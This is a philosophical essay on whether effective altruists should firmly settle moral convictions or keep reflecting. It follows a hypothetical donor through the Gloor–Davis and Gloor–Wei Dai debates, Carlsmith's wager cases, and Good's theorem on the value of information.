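In *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (2025), Marcus Davis, who runs the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compares many of the moral questions that divide effective altruists to a dispute among biologists. He imagines ten rival theories about the origin of life. Biologists have argued over them for decades, no decisive evidence is likely to appear, and each scientist has an incentive to defend the theory he started with. Davis thinks an outsider should give her favourite theory a probability of about 10%, and a biologist in the field shouldn't go much above 20%, even if many of his colleagues claim to be 75% sure.

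But some realists trust their present moral opinions more than others do. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher writing in 1930, thought that a mature person who considers basic duties, such as keeping promises, can see that they hold, much as she can see that a mathematical axiom is true. Michael Huemer thinks our moral intuitions have a substantial chance of being false because bias and wording influence them. Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* uses this difference to explain why Ross stayed close to common sense while Huemer wants to revise it. A realist who agrees with Ross could reasonably guard her belief in a few simple duties, because someone who already knows the truth has good reason not to let office jokes change her mind. The case against guarding is therefore strongest for disputed opinions, such as the view that strangers matter exactly as much as neighbours, which many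 careful people reject even though hardly anyone denies that strangers matter.

A realist also needs a reason to think that disputed moral questions have answers, as unsolved arithmetic problems do. Gloor doubts that the moral questions have answers, because moral philosophers lack the kind of agreed methods that mathematicians and chemists have for settling what counts as knowledge in their fields.

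Parfit was more hopeful, writing in 1984 that non-religious ethics was still at a very early stage and that it was "not irrational to have high hopes" of eventual agreement. He later argued that three of the main moral theories converge. Gloor agrees that this sort of convergence would be the right evidence for realism, but he expects it to cover easy cases, such as the wrongness of torturing innocent children, and not the questions on which effective altruists disagree.

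### Discovered and chosen values

If Gloor is right, Hannah can still ask what she would value if she were perfectly wise and informed. The first of two possibilities Gloor distinguishes is that this question already has a definite answer, fixed by what she is like now. She is then in much the same position as a realist, except that the answer is hers alone. She should hold a view firmly when she has good evidence that it is the answer. If she guards an opinion too early, she may preserve a mistake by her own standards.

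On this view, other people's disagreement still counts as evidence, but only to the extent that they resemble Hannah. If her sister has the same temperament, reads the same books and ends up putting neighbours first, Hannah should wonder whether she would too. She can learn less from a stranger who began with very different concerns.

The other possibility is that her values are under-defined, so that no answer exists until she settles on one. She should still find out what the options are, but after that she would be wrong to wait to discover the right one, and no particular moment to decide would be too early or too late. Gloor thinks the truth is somewhere between these two possibilities, and the balance may differ from one question to another. Hannah might discover, by meeting the people her money goes to, that she can't stand the thought of a child dying for lack of a cheap medicine.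 But she may have to decide how much of her own family's comfort to give up for such children.

### Mountains and athletes

Gloor compares moral views to mountains to explain when it makes sense to hold one firmly. A mountain is a complete and consistent moral view, and the rocks are considerations that strike a person as important, such as the fact that a distant child can suffer as much as a near one.

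Someone who sees only fog can't tell whether there is one mountain behind it, several, or a heap of rubble. She should be unsure whether moral realism is true, and if she wants to act morally, she has good reason to keep exploring. Someone who clearly sees a single peak is justified in being a realist and knows where to go.

A third person also has a clear view, but she sees several peaks, so it makes no sense for her to ask which is the correct one. If she wants to act morally, she may be unable to choose because any choice feels arbitrary, or she may give several peaks some weight. She may also find that one of them is already hers. She can then climb it, knowing that other sensible people will climb a different one.

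A person's impression of morality may be mistaken. Gloor gives the example of someone who sees a group of hills and concludes that there is no single peak, when the hills are only the outskirts of an enormous mountain in the distance. Some uncertainty always remains, which gives everyone a reason to reflect more, but that reason is weaker for someone whose moral motivation is already attached to something she can see clearly.

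He makes the same point with athletes. Suppose a girl grows up wanting to be as fit as possible, then learns that the ideal body for a marathon differs from the ideal body for a 100-metre sprint. No further fact settles which is really fitter. She may not mind which she trains for, but if she finds she loves distance running, it would be strange to tell her to stop because a sprinter could reasonably have chosen otherwise. Similarly, two people who both want to do good impartially might disagree about whether it is good to create additional happy people, and each might organise her life around her own answer.

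The comparison between a marathon runner and a sprinter works best for people who share an aim and interpret it differently. Hannah and a colleague who puts neighbours first may not share one, since the colleague may not want to be impartial. In that case they are more like an athlete and a cook. Runners also don't usually think that sprinters are wronging anybody. Hannah may well think that her colleagues' indifference leaves children to die, which makes it harder for her to see this as a difference in personal taste.

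### The wager on realism

Some people who doubt that there is a single moral truth still act as though there were one, because they feel that their actions would matter much less without it. This reasoning predates Gloor's posts. According to *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, held a version of it in 1997, and some effective altruists in Oxford defended it later. The essay's first reply is that moral realism doesn't make sense, so betting on it is like praying to an all-good square circle because the reward would be enormous if it existed.

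Gloor takes a similar view of non-naturalist realism, which holds that there are moral facts that can't be reduced to facts about the natural world. But he finds a more modest realism intelligible, which claims that careful thinkers reflecting under ideal conditions would all come to favour the same moral view. He thinks this is probably false, but it could be true, which raises the question of whether Hannah should act as if it were. That would mean keeping an open mind for as long as possible, to give herself the best chance of finding the truth.

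Gloor gives no formula, but his argument can take the form of a comparison. Hannah should set her conviction aside and reflect if

p × G > (1 − p) × L

Here p is the probability that there is a single moral truth, G is what she would gain from open-minded reflection if there is one, and L is what she would lose from it if there isn't.

For someone who sees several peaks and favours none, L is zero. They have no view to give up, so even a small chance of finding the truth is reason enough to keep looking, provided that the search doesn't take time they need for something else. But if Hannah is already convinced that she should help strangers, open-minded reflection might lead her to another peak. By her present values that would be a loss, because strangers would go without her help. If G and L are equal, she should reopen the question only if p is more than 50%. If she thinks there is a 10%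 chance of a single truth, the possible loss counts nine times as much as the possible gain.

L depends on how likely Hannah is to end up with a different view. Suppose that, if there is no single truth, open-minded reflection would bring her back to her present view nine times out of ten. Her expected loss is then a tenth as large, and if the possible gain stays the same, reflection is worthwhile whenever p is above about 9%. So the argument gives a robust conviction less protection than it seems to, because its holder risks little by examining it. Fragile convictions get more protection, though they may be the ones that most need examining.

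### Whether convictions matter equally either way

The comparison also assumes that helping strangers matters to Hannah as much without a single truth as with one. If she thinks everything matters k times as much when there is one, the condition becomes

p × k × G > (1 − p) × L

If p is 10% and G equals L, she should reopen the question whenever k is more than 9. A person who feels that little matters without a moral truth could easily choose a k that high, so the answer depends largely on whether Gloor can justify setting k at 1.

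His reason is that a conviction consists of the same things whether or not there is a single moral truth. Hannah finds certain features of the world, such as a child's need for medicine, important enough to build her life around. If every careful thinker would do the same, her view is the moral truth, and if only some would, it is one defensible view among several. The two cases differ in what other people would think, but the child needs the medicine in both.

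Carlsmith proposes a test of whether someone really believes that nothing matters without moral realism. His target is the wager on non-naturalist realism, but his cases also work for other kinds of realism. In one case, an angel who knows whether realism is true offers a person $100 if it is. If it isn't, she will burn that person, their family and a hundred innocent children alive. Someone who believes that nothing matters without realism should take the deal, even if they think realism has only a 1% chance of being true. Carlsmith hopes that people drawn to the wager will notice that they wouldn't take it.

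He also gives a version with smaller stakes, in which Martha's red button saves one life if non-naturalist realism is true and her blue button saves some larger number if it is false. Suppose the person choosing thinks there is a 10% chance that this kind of realism is true, a 1% chance that it is false but things still matter, and an 89% chance that nothing matters. If they count only lives that matter, they will value the buttons equally when the blue one saves ten people. If they also think that lives matter ten times as much under realism, the blue one has to save 100 for them to value the buttons equally. They would therefore prefer a 10% chance of saving one person to a 90% chance of saving 99.

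Most people would probably press the blue button, which suggests that their concern for others doesn't depend on a theory of ethics. Carlsmith would press it even if it gave only a 50% chance of saving one person when realism is false. But he admits some pull towards the idea that things would matter more if realism were true.

Some people feel the pull much more strongly. Gloor reports that Parfit said his life's work would have been in vain if he was wrong about the nature of morality. Someone whose deepest wish is to do whatever is objectively right would lose her aim if nothing were objectively right. So Gloor's premise is partly a claim about psychology, and it fits Hannah better than Parfit, because her concern began with a boy who was begging, not with the concept of duty.

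Even if a conviction matters equally to someone whether or not there is a single moral truth, how firmly she should hold it may depend on whether there is one. If there is, disagreement from many careful people is evidence that she has missed it. Their disagreement may give her no reason to change her mind if there isn't.

### Firmness about an arbitrary choice

It can still seem odd to dedicate a life to one peak while admitting that others are just as defensible. Gloor imagines a critic who raises this objection. The critic understands why someone might be indifferent between the peaks but not why she would favour one, and suspects that such arbitrariness goes against the meaning of morality.

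Gloor first answers that many anti-realists, including plenty of effective altruists, do form definite moral views. The critic replies that perhaps they shouldn't. Gloor then describes how such a view might develop. Someone reads the drowning child argument and comes to care more about relieving poverty than about owning a luxury watch. She goes on to harder questions, such as what makes a life go well, and feels some pressure to answer them because they seem important. Along the way she decides that anti-realism is probably true. Her motivation came from particular people and their needs, so learning that others may weigh those needs differently doesn't take it away.

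This shows that someone can hold a moral view firmly without being confused. Hannah's choice is arbitrary in the sense that the facts don't force it on everyone, but she can still give reasons for it and say what would be lost if she gave it up. The objection is stronger when she can't. If she holds a view about creating happy people only because of which book she read first, and would have cared just as much about the opposite view if she had read a different book first, she has less reason to guard it.

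### Moral theories and the value of simplicity

Zhao raises a different problem, which applies more to ambitious theories such as utilitarianism than to individual opinions. In Zhao's view, giving up many ordinary moral judgments for a consistent, simple and deep theory makes sense only if there are moral facts for the theory to match.

The realist's justification works as it does in science. When two students hand in identical essays, a teacher suspects that they worked together, because two students working separately would almost never produce the same text. Now take ten kinds of act that people ordinarily think wrong, such as injuring someone or breaking a promise. If ten unrelated duties explain these judgments, each act could have turned out either wrong or permissible, which makes 2^10, or 1,024, possible patterns. Only one of these matches what people think. If a single feature explains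 them all, and there are 50 features it might be, there are only 50 possible patterns. Assuming that the patterns in each group are equally likely, the judgments people actually make are about 20 times as probable on the simple explanation:

(1/50) / (1/1,024) ≈ 20

A realist should therefore prefer the simple explanation, unless she started out thinking the complicated one was more than about 20 times as plausible, or she trusts the ordinary judgments that conflict with the simple one. Ross would object to treating the 1,024 patterns as equally likely, because he thought the duties were self-evident.

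An anti-realist can't use this argument, because it treats simplicity as a sign of truth. Zhao considers three substitutes and rejects them all:

- **Convenience.** A simple theory might be easier to use. But most people judge everyday cases without effort, while a utilitarian may need to do long calculations. There is also no clear way to decide how many ordinary judgments a gain in convenience is worth.
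- **Fairness.** Perhaps people shouldn't draw a moral distinction that no deeper principle supports. But most people are surer that drowning someone is worse than letting him drown than they are of any such rule, and every theory has to stop explaining somewhere.
- **Taste.** Some philosophers just want their values to form a whole. But moral judgments apply to other people and license blame. Zhao compares someone who imposes a theory on this basis to a person who insists on a film when all his friends want to go to the park.

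How far this affects Gloor depends on what "realism" means. Zhao uses the word for any view on which there are moral truths, even truths that depend on people's minds. If there is already a fact about what a wiser Hannah would value, and moral claims are about such facts, Hannah may count as a realist in his sense and could treat simplicity as evidence. She can't treat it as evidence where her values are partly up to her. Gloor might answer the complaint about taste by saying that Hannah's view is a goal for her own life and doesn't justify blaming people who live differently. But then Hannah has to give up some of what people normally mean when they call something wrong.

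Zhao allows more modest changes, such as removing a contradiction that has become a nuisance or dropping a distinction that someone rejects on reflection. Hannah can keep her conviction despite his argument if she cares more about the distant child than about the coat. But if she is an anti-realist in Zhao's sense and gave up her old opinion about the coat only because the new principle was tidier, she needs a better reason for the change.

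### The exchange between Davis and Gloor

Davis anticipated that some anti-realists would dismiss his call for uncertainty because they think whatever they value is right for them. He replied that this response works only for someone willing to ignore evidence and argument altogether. Such a person would also have to accept a character invented by Parfit, who cares about everyone within a mile of his home and not at all about anyone further away.

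When the article appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2025, Gloor replied in the comments. He agreed that this kind of anti-realism is inadequate. But he thought Davis had implied that confidence about disputed questions, such as whether creating happy people matters, is imprudent, and he argued that it can be sensible for some people. He suggested that ethics is partly like choosing a career, where a person can do research and make mistakes, but her own interests also count.

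Davis thought this gave too much weight to personal fit. He also objected to Gloor's remark that anti-realism is "obviously true", since most English-speaking philosophers accept realism or lean towards it. Gloor answered that those philosophers are often very confident themselves, so anyone who thinks such confidence is unwise has less reason to defer to them. He added that about 70% of philosophers of religion believe in God, but this doesn't persuade everyone else to believe. He would rather trust effective altruists, who base their lives on the answers. Doing so may make them more careful, but it also gives them more to lose by admitting a mistake.

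They also disagreed about whether a question can have an answer that nobody can find. Davis pointed out that there is a fact about how life began even if the evidence has gone. Gloor replied that a suitably placed observer could have watched it happen, whereas some realists believe in moral facts that even an ideal observer might get wrong. Davis remarked that by this stage each of them was offering analogies the other rejected, and neither had the kind of evidence that settles disputes in science. Gloor said this was partly what he meant by anti-realism.

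Davis said he wasn't especially confident that Gloor was wrong, and their positions are closer than they sound. Davis puts the probability that a theory is the single correct one at 10 or 20%. Hannah can accept that estimate and still be 95% sure that she will go on wanting to help strangers. But that 95% is her confidence about what she will want, so she would be wrong to tell her colleagues that she was 95% sure they were mistaken. And since Davis's argument also applies to theories about the nature of morality, she shouldn't be too sure that anti-realism makes his estimate irrelevant to her.

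### Fanaticism

Gloor's imaginary critic also worries that well-meaning people who commit themselves to different moral views may end up fighting each other. The critic suggests that everyone might be safer believing in a single moral truth that they had to look for together.

Gloor thinks realism is the more dangerous belief. A realist who is sure of her theory may conclude that anyone who disagrees is mistaken, and that her theory also determines how she should treat them. An anti-realist decides what to live for separately from how to treat people who live for something else. Since she believes several views are defensible, she has no obvious reason to think hers entitles her to cheat. Gloor compares her to a Democrat or Republican who badly wants to win but still respects the result of an election.

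Suppose Hannah helps run a small charitable fund with a friend. Hannah wants to spend the money on treating sick children, while her friend would rather spend it on preventing human extinction. Hannah finds a report that supports her friend's choice, and she could leave it out of their meeting papers. Believing that her friend's view is defensible doesn't by itself give her a reason to include the report, because children will die if the money goes elsewhere, and her own values give priority to saving them. She also needs to care about dealing honestly with people who disagree with her, and to let that limit what she does to help strangers. Gloor seems to accept this, since he asks whether a person's moral views are all that matters to her or whether she puts an ethics of respect and cooperation above them.

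A realist can make the same commitment. She may believe that the moral truth forbids cheating, but disagreement from careful people gives her a reason for doubt that an anti-realist may lack. Gloor offers no evidence about whether realists or anti-realists behave worse. He makes an exception for people who cheat first, and thinks it usually makes sense to fight back against them. Hannah should be careful with that exception, because the more she cares about sick children, the more easily she will believe that her friend has already cheated.

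## What is gained and lost by settling a view early

Hannah has to decide how to treat her view about strangers before philosophers agree about realism. She can start guarding it at 25, or she can leave it open and see what she thinks once she has read more and met more people. A well-known theorem supports leaving it open as the safer choice, but only if her goals stay the same while she learns. In that case, knowing more ought to help her whatever the answer turns out to be.

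### Why free information is worth having

The statistician I. J. Good published the theorem in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey had sketched it in an unpublished note and that Hosiasson had anticipated it in 1931. The theorem applies to a person who always chooses the option with the highest expected value. By her own estimate, she never does worse by looking at free evidence before deciding, and she does better if there is any chance that the evidence will change her choice.

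Suppose Hannah is choosing between two charities. The first will certainly treat 10 children with her money. The second will treat 18 if its new method works and none if it doesn't, and she thinks the chances are even. If she chooses now, she should pick the first, because the second will treat only nine on average. But if she can first read a free report that shows whether the method works, she can give to the second charity if it does and to the first if it doesn't. Her money is then equally likely to treat 18 children or 10, which raises the average from 10 to 14.

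Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the general proof by comparing two quantities:

value of choosing now = max over A of Σ P(K) × U(A, K)

value of learning first = Σ P(e) × [max over A of Σ P(K given e) × U(A, K)]

Here A is an act, K is a way the world might be, e is a possible piece of evidence, and U is how good the result would be. In the first line, Hannah has to pick one act for every case, while in the second she can pick a different act for each piece of evidence. She could still pick the same act every time, so the second quantity can't be smaller than the first.

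### Moral information and past mistakes

The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord extend this reasoning to ethics in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). They treat the answer to a moral question as information whose expected value a person can compare with the resources needed to find it.

Suppose Hannah is 80% sure that strangers count as much as neighbours. A year of giving abroad is worth 100 if they do and 20 if they count less, while a year of giving locally is worth 40 either way. She should give abroad, which has an expected value of 84. If she could learn the true answer first, she would switch to local giving in the 20% of cases where strangers count less, and the expected value would rise to 88. The answer is therefore worth 4 per year of giving, or 160 if she expects to give for 40 years, which is nearly two years of donations. Reading can't make her certain, so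 she should spend less than that on it, but a few weekends would clearly be worthwhile.

An anti-realist can make the same calculation by asking what Hannah would think if she were wiser. In either case, the calculation depends on the assumption that she will still care enough to act on what she finds out.

Another reason to keep looking is that people have confidently held moral views that now seem terrible. Even a thinker as careful as Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature. Gloor offers Jeremy Bentham as a counterpoint in a footnote to *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. In the late 18th century, Bentham already supported equal rights for women, the abolition of slavery and legal protection for animals, so it was possible to get these questions right even then. But most of his contemporaries disagreed with him and were presumably just as confident. If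 everyone at the time had guarded their moral opinions, they would have protected many more mistakes than insights.

In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described an extreme way of guarding opinions, which he called the method of tenacity. A person picks an answer, keeps repeating it to himself and turns away from anything that might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case it misled him about free trade. Peirce admitted that the method can bring peace of mind and that its users are often decisive. But he thought it would fail in practice because its users live among people who think differently, and sooner or later they realize that those people's opinions may be as good as their own.

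A conviction in Gloor's sense is less rigid than this, since it allows changes the person would endorse. Peirce's prediction is also less reassuring than it sounds, because Hannah's colleagues could wear down her opinion just by disagreeing with her every day, about as easily if it were sound as if it were mistaken.

### When learning changes the goal

Good's proof rests on several assumptions, which Skyrms spells out. Looking at the evidence must not spoil anything, as it does in an Abbott and Costello film when Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks it by lighting it. The person must also be certain that she will respond properly to what she learns. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. Finally, she must be certain that she will then choose the best act by the standards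 she has now. Skyrms's compulsive loser fails this condition because he draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst option.

If Hannah's goals change, she won't be irrational like the compulsive loser, but the results may be nearly as bad by her present standards. Suppose she can get the report on the second charity only by attending a week-long course run by people who think giving abroad is naive. She thinks there is a 40% chance that peer pressure will leave her indifferent to strangers, in which case she will give the money to her old school and no children will get treatment. If she attends, she will help an average of 0.6 × 14 = 8.4 children, fewer than the 10 she can help by choosing now. The course is worth attending only if the chance of losing her concern is below about 29%.

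*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* identifies the assumption that fails here, which is that learning something doesn't change how good each outcome is. A standard reply to apparent exceptions to the theorem, as Wheeler describes it, is that they all involve a hidden cost of learning, so the information was never free. Hannah could accept this and count the risk to her values as a cost of the course. But the theorem covers only free information, so it would no longer imply that she should attend. To work out the cost, she would also have to know whether a change in her goals would be a loss, and if the course might teach her something about what she owes her neighbours, she is unsure whether it would be.

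According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, Good's theorem doesn't hold for people with imprecise beliefs or desires, at least on the plausible theories of how such people should choose. Someone with imprecise values about creating happy people therefore can't assume that more evidence will help her, because she has no settled standard for judging the result.

### Making a goal more precise

Some changes to a person's values are safer than others. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a counterpart of Good's theorem for people who work out their existing values in more detail.

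Suppose Hannah wants to help strangers but hasn't thought about what kind of help matters most. She could pay for medicine or schooling. She expects that if she thought about it, one would turn out to be worth 14 to her and the other 6, but she doesn't know which. If she acts now, she is equally likely to fund either, so she gets 10 on average. If she thinks first, she can choose the one worth 14.

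London and Mohseni need two conditions for this result. She must think it possible that the versions of her plan differ in value, since otherwise there is nothing to discover. And her present valuation must already match what she expects to think later:

present value of the plan = expected value of [q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

Here u₁ and u₂ are the values she will give to the two versions after thinking, and q is the chance that the vague plan leads to the first version. The condition requires that she not expect to care less about the plan as a whole after thinking about it. If Hannah expects ten years at the firm to halve her concern for strangers, the condition fails and so does the guarantee.

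The theorem also measures success by the values she has afterwards, so it should reassure her only if those values are still recognisably hers. London and Mohseni say they exclude experiences that transform what a person wants. The changes in their model come "from more precise specification of commitments that an agent already endorses."

They also explain when to stop if thinking takes time or effort. Suppose Hannah expects her first evening of thought to be worth 4, the second 2, the third 1 and the fourth 0.5, and each evening takes time and effort she values at 0.8. She should stop after three evenings, with a net gain of 7 − 2.4 = 4.6, because the fourth would be worth less than the effort it takes. This rule works when each evening is worth less than the one before. That is plausible when someone is sorting through familiar options, but less so for moral questions, where a book read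 on the tenth evening could overturn all the earlier thinking.

So Hannah has little reason to protect the details of her view. She can treat the claim that strangers matter as settled and keep asking what would help them most.

### When a guard is worth having

Deciding whether to guard the central claim is harder. The following calculation uses hypothetical numbers to illustrate.

Suppose that reflecting for a few years has a 20% chance of correcting an error in Hannah's view, which would be worth 50. It also has a 10% chance of corrupting a sound view, which would cost 60. The delay costs 2 whatever happens. The expected value of reflecting is then

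0.2 × 50 − 0.1 × 60 − 2 = 10 − 6 − 2 = 2

Settling the view now and never thinking about it again is worth 0, so reflecting is slightly better. Hannah could also reflect with a safeguard. One safeguard might block 80% of corruption but only 30% of correction, while a cruder one might block 60% of both.

| What Hannah does | Value of corrections | Cost of corruption | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
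| Settles the view and never reflects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reflects without a guard | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Uses a guard that blocks 80% of corruption and 30% of correction | 7 | 1.2 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Uses a guard that blocks 60% of both | 4 | 2.4 | 2 | −0.4 |

The first guard nearly doubles the value of reflecting. The second makes reflecting worse than not reflecting, because Hannah still bears the loss from the delay but misses most of the benefit. Guarding helps here only if it blocks bad influences sufficiently more than good ones. A guard that blocks a share *a* of corruption and a share *b* of correction adds 6*a* − 10*b*, so *a* must be more than about 1.7 times *b*.

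If the numbers were different, corruption might be the bigger danger. A crude guard would then make reflection less harmful, but Hannah would do even better to settle her view early and avoid the delay.

These numbers can help in choosing among the ways people protect their opinions. If she refuses to read any critic, she blocks correction at least as effectively as corruption. She should do much better if she doesn't let jokes at lunch change her mind but makes time for the thoughtful critic at the firm. This method doesn't work for questions on which her values are under-defined, because there may be no fact about which changes are corrections.

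### What settling a view offers

The calculation leaves out some benefits of settling a view. One is that it lets people commit to kinds of help that take years of preparation. Hannah can donate on her best guess, but if she wants to run clinics in Mozambique, she will have to learn Portuguese and train in public health, which makes sense only if she expects to want the same thing when she finishes. Someone who reconsiders everything each spring may never stick with one plan long enough to become good at helping people.

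A settled view may also motivate her to work harder. In October and November 2025, Gloor and Wei Dai argued about early convictions in the comments under *Reminder: Morality is unsolved*, someone else's post on the discussion site LessWrong. Gloor wrote that philosophy had fascinated him from a young age, but he doubted he could have found the same energy for it if he had expected to stay uncertain about most of it. He could imagine someone writing whole books about assumptions they don't hold, but the stakes would have felt lower to him without any prospect of reaching a conclusion. He also thought he would have done less with his abilities if he hadn't known that his purpose was to reduce suffering.

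Gloor also thinks other people benefit from this kind of commitment. He supports an approach in which altruists with different values agree on a shared list of important projects and divide the work by talent. But he expects them to miss some projects, especially unpopular or distressing ones, unless a few people care intensely about particular values. He believes he would have thought of far fewer important considerations if he had been less sure of his own values. This is one person's account of himself, and he can't know what he would have achieved with a more open mind. People who are sure of their values may also put a lot of energy into the wrong projects.

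Settling some questions also gives Hannah definite values to act on, which she might not get from waiting. It also protects her from drift, since her opinions can change before she is ready to examine them. Wei Dai says in *Metaethics and Metaphilosophy as AI Alignment's Central Philosophical Problems*, a draft he posted in the same discussion, that competition for status drives much of human morality. A group starts to admire some trait, its members try to outdo one another, and the standard becomes more and more extreme. To the people involved, this feels like moral progress. His example is devotion to parents in China, where people eventually treated as a model someone who had cut off a piece of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent.

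Another commenter found the example less strange than it sounds. In the stories, the flesh always cures the parent, so the closest modern equivalent would be donating an organ. If so, the main mistake was about medicine. But Wei Dai's general point is a problem for his own advice to wait. If status can reshape people's values without their noticing, someone who protects none of her views for 20 years may end up with whatever values her friends admired during that time. His point is equally a problem for Hannah, since the approval of generous people may have shaped the view she wants to protect.

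### What settling a view can cost

The most obvious drawback of settling a view early is missing a correction, but an early conviction can also cause needless conflict. London and Mohseni describe an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both want it. If each thinks only about whether they get the orange, one person's gain is the other's loss. Once they ask what they want it for, they find that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have everything they care about. In London and Mohseni's model of bargaining, both sides expect to gain from working out their values this way, and they gain more when they care about different things.

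When Hannah and her friend decide how to spend their charitable fund, she could make the mistake of insisting on a position without asking why she holds it. If she has committed herself to "children's medicine and nothing else", and her friend to "preventing extinction and nothing else", they can only split the money. If they each ask why they chose their cause, they might both want to fund a system that detects outbreaks of disease early, because it would protect sick children and could also help stop a catastrophic pandemic. London and Mohseni note that this doesn't work for contests like chess, where one player's win always means the other's loss, and two people can have opposed goals.

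A conviction can also become an identity that limits a person. Suppose Hannah decides at 25 that someone who cares about strangers shouldn't have children, because children are expensive. By 45 she has told many people about her decision and may have trouble imagining herself without it. She has also never been a parent, an experience that might have changed her mind. The more she has given up for her view, the more it will hurt to find out that she was wrong, and the more tempted she will be to avoid questioning it.

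### What to settle now and what to leave

Wei Dai argued for waiting in a comment on Gloor's 2022 post. He is confused about several topics that seem highly relevant to what matters, such as the nature of consciousness and whether some possible worlds are in some sense more real than others. He asks how it can be safe to form moral convictions before understanding these topics. He also thinks he may one day have access to technology that makes him more intelligent, which would help him think of new arguments and better understand existing ones. He would rather form no convictions until that happens or he has nearly given up hope of it. Finally, he worries that he could keep a conviction only by hard-coding it.

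Gloor agreed about consciousness. Nearly everyone is still confused about it, and he doesn't think people urgently need an answer, so he and Wei Dai can sensibly leave it for later. But other questions don't depend on consciousness, and Gloor thinks some people can reasonably settle one early if they need an answer soon and understand the options well enough to doubt that a new argument will surprise them. He gives these examples:

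- **Whether to live for others or for oneself.** Everyone has to make this choice, even if they choose a mixture. Some arguments and experiences might change a person's mind, such as Peter Singer's essay on famine or meeting people who live in hardship. But anyone can look into these now, without waiting for a new theory or a more intelligent adviser.
- **How to reason about morality.** This includes the choice between realist and anti-realist ways of reasoning, and nobody can reflect at all without settling some of it.
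- **Broad features of population ethics.** A person might settle whether she thinks a world without people would be a loss. Philosophers have proved that no theory of population ethics can satisfy every condition that seems reasonable, so Gloor doesn't expect any new argument to win everyone over. He has in mind confidence about the general direction, which doesn't require a detailed theory.

Gloor adds some questions in decision theory that affect how a person should cooperate with others who share only some of her values.

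The first example is the most convincing. Hannah already knows roughly what she would give up by helping others and how much they would benefit, and people need her help now. The third is weaker because, even if no argument will ever persuade everyone, one might still persuade Hannah. Even if she knows the philosophers will keep disagreeing, she may not know which side she would take after reading them.

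Gloor may also be too willing to leave questions about consciousness open. A donor choosing between a charity for people and one for farmed fish needs a view about what fish can feel before she gives. She could act on a rough probability without forming a conviction, but she could do the same in population ethics. So urgency by itself isn't a good reason to guard an opinion. Guarding an opinion matters more when someone has to commit years of her life or expects pressure to change her mind.

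### Good and bad reasons

Gloor ends the 2022 post with a list of reasons for and against settling a view early. He calls the list subjective and incomplete, and he wrote it assuming that he is right about anti-realism.

| Course | Good reasons | Bad reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving most questions to later reflection | She has tried to form opinions and is still unsure. Or she suspects that her picture of the options is incomplete or misguided. | She has never practised forming her own views and takes the feeling of arbitrariness as a sign that she isn't ready. Or she trusts herself less just because other people have different basic intuitions. Or she assumes, without examining the idea, that nothing matters if realism is false. |
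| Forming some convictions early | She can't help it, and she understands the main options well. Or she doubts that she could resist unwanted changes while reflecting, and her present views feel too important to risk. | She thinks anti-realism means she can't be wrong about her values. Or she thinks a rational person must have precisely defined goals. |

A realist would probably classify one of these reasons differently, because she would count other careful people's intuitions as evidence against her own.

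Both good reasons for forming convictions early also depend on conditions. Hannah's confidence is a good reason only if she understands the alternatives, because someone who has strongly moralized an issue after hearing one side also can't help feeling confident. If she doubts that she can resist bad influences, that is a reason to guard her view only if she can guard it in a way that still lets good arguments through.

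### The 2025 exchange

By 2025 the two men were arguing mainly about whether people should settle the basic assumptions they reason with. Wei Dai expected much better tools for testing such assumptions in the future. For example, a person might be able to ask what she would conclude if she adopted a certain way of reasoning and thought about a topic for a hundred years. He asked why anyone should lock in assumptions before people could answer such questions.

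Wei Dai also asked whether Gloor would give other people the same advice. If philosophy becomes much clearer to someone with an IQ of 200, would Gloor tell a person with an IQ of 100 to settle on the assumptions that seem right to them today? Would he have given that advice to people a thousand years ago? If not, Wei Dai suggested, Gloor should wait too.

Gloor replied that this would convince him if the questions didn't already seem clear to him. He said he understands several areas of philosophy poorly and is happy to wait on those. But he asked what would happen if the more intelligent version of Wei Dai saw many more considerations and still felt disoriented. Dai would then have given up years of purposeful work without getting an answer.

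Gloor also repeated his argument that staying uncertain isn't a neutral choice, because reflection can't finish without some commitments. He asked Wei Dai to imagine having strong attachments of his own, and suggested that going back to uncertainty would then feel wrong.

Wei Dai's question about people a thousand years ago supports his case up to a point. They held many views that seem dreadful now, so it would have been a pity to make those views permanent. But a woman in 1025 still had to decide how to treat her servants, and if she had declined to form any moral convictions, she would probably have followed custom. Waiting helps someone who can put off the decision and will still be around when the answer comes. Hannah can leave some of her savings in an account for charity until she knows more, but that money won't help a child who is ill this year.

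The exchange also suggests that it is hard to be sure one understands the options. Gloor said he wasn't very worried about the central arguments of his series because hardly anyone had challenged them in detail. Another commenter replied that effective altruists and the related LessWrong community had gone more than a decade without challenging the real weaknesses in their favourite theory of probability. Wei Dai added that he didn't think it worth his time to argue against each particular position. Gloor then withdrew the remark and said only that his critics were on no firmer ground than he was. If Hannah hears no good objections to her view, her friends may all have started from the same assumptions, or her critics may not think it worth their time to argue.

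### Between settling and waiting

People can guard a view for a time without guarding it for life. Descartes did something similar when he decided to doubt all his opinions and rebuild them from the beginning. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he compares this to rebuilding a house, whose owner needs somewhere else to live during the work. He therefore adopted a provisional morality, which was to follow the laws and customs of his country and the most moderate opinions of sensible people. Once he had decided on a course of action, he would stick to it as firmly as if he were certain it was right. He gives the example of a traveller lost in a forest, who does best to keep walking in one direction because he will at least come out somewhere, which is probably better than staying in the middle.

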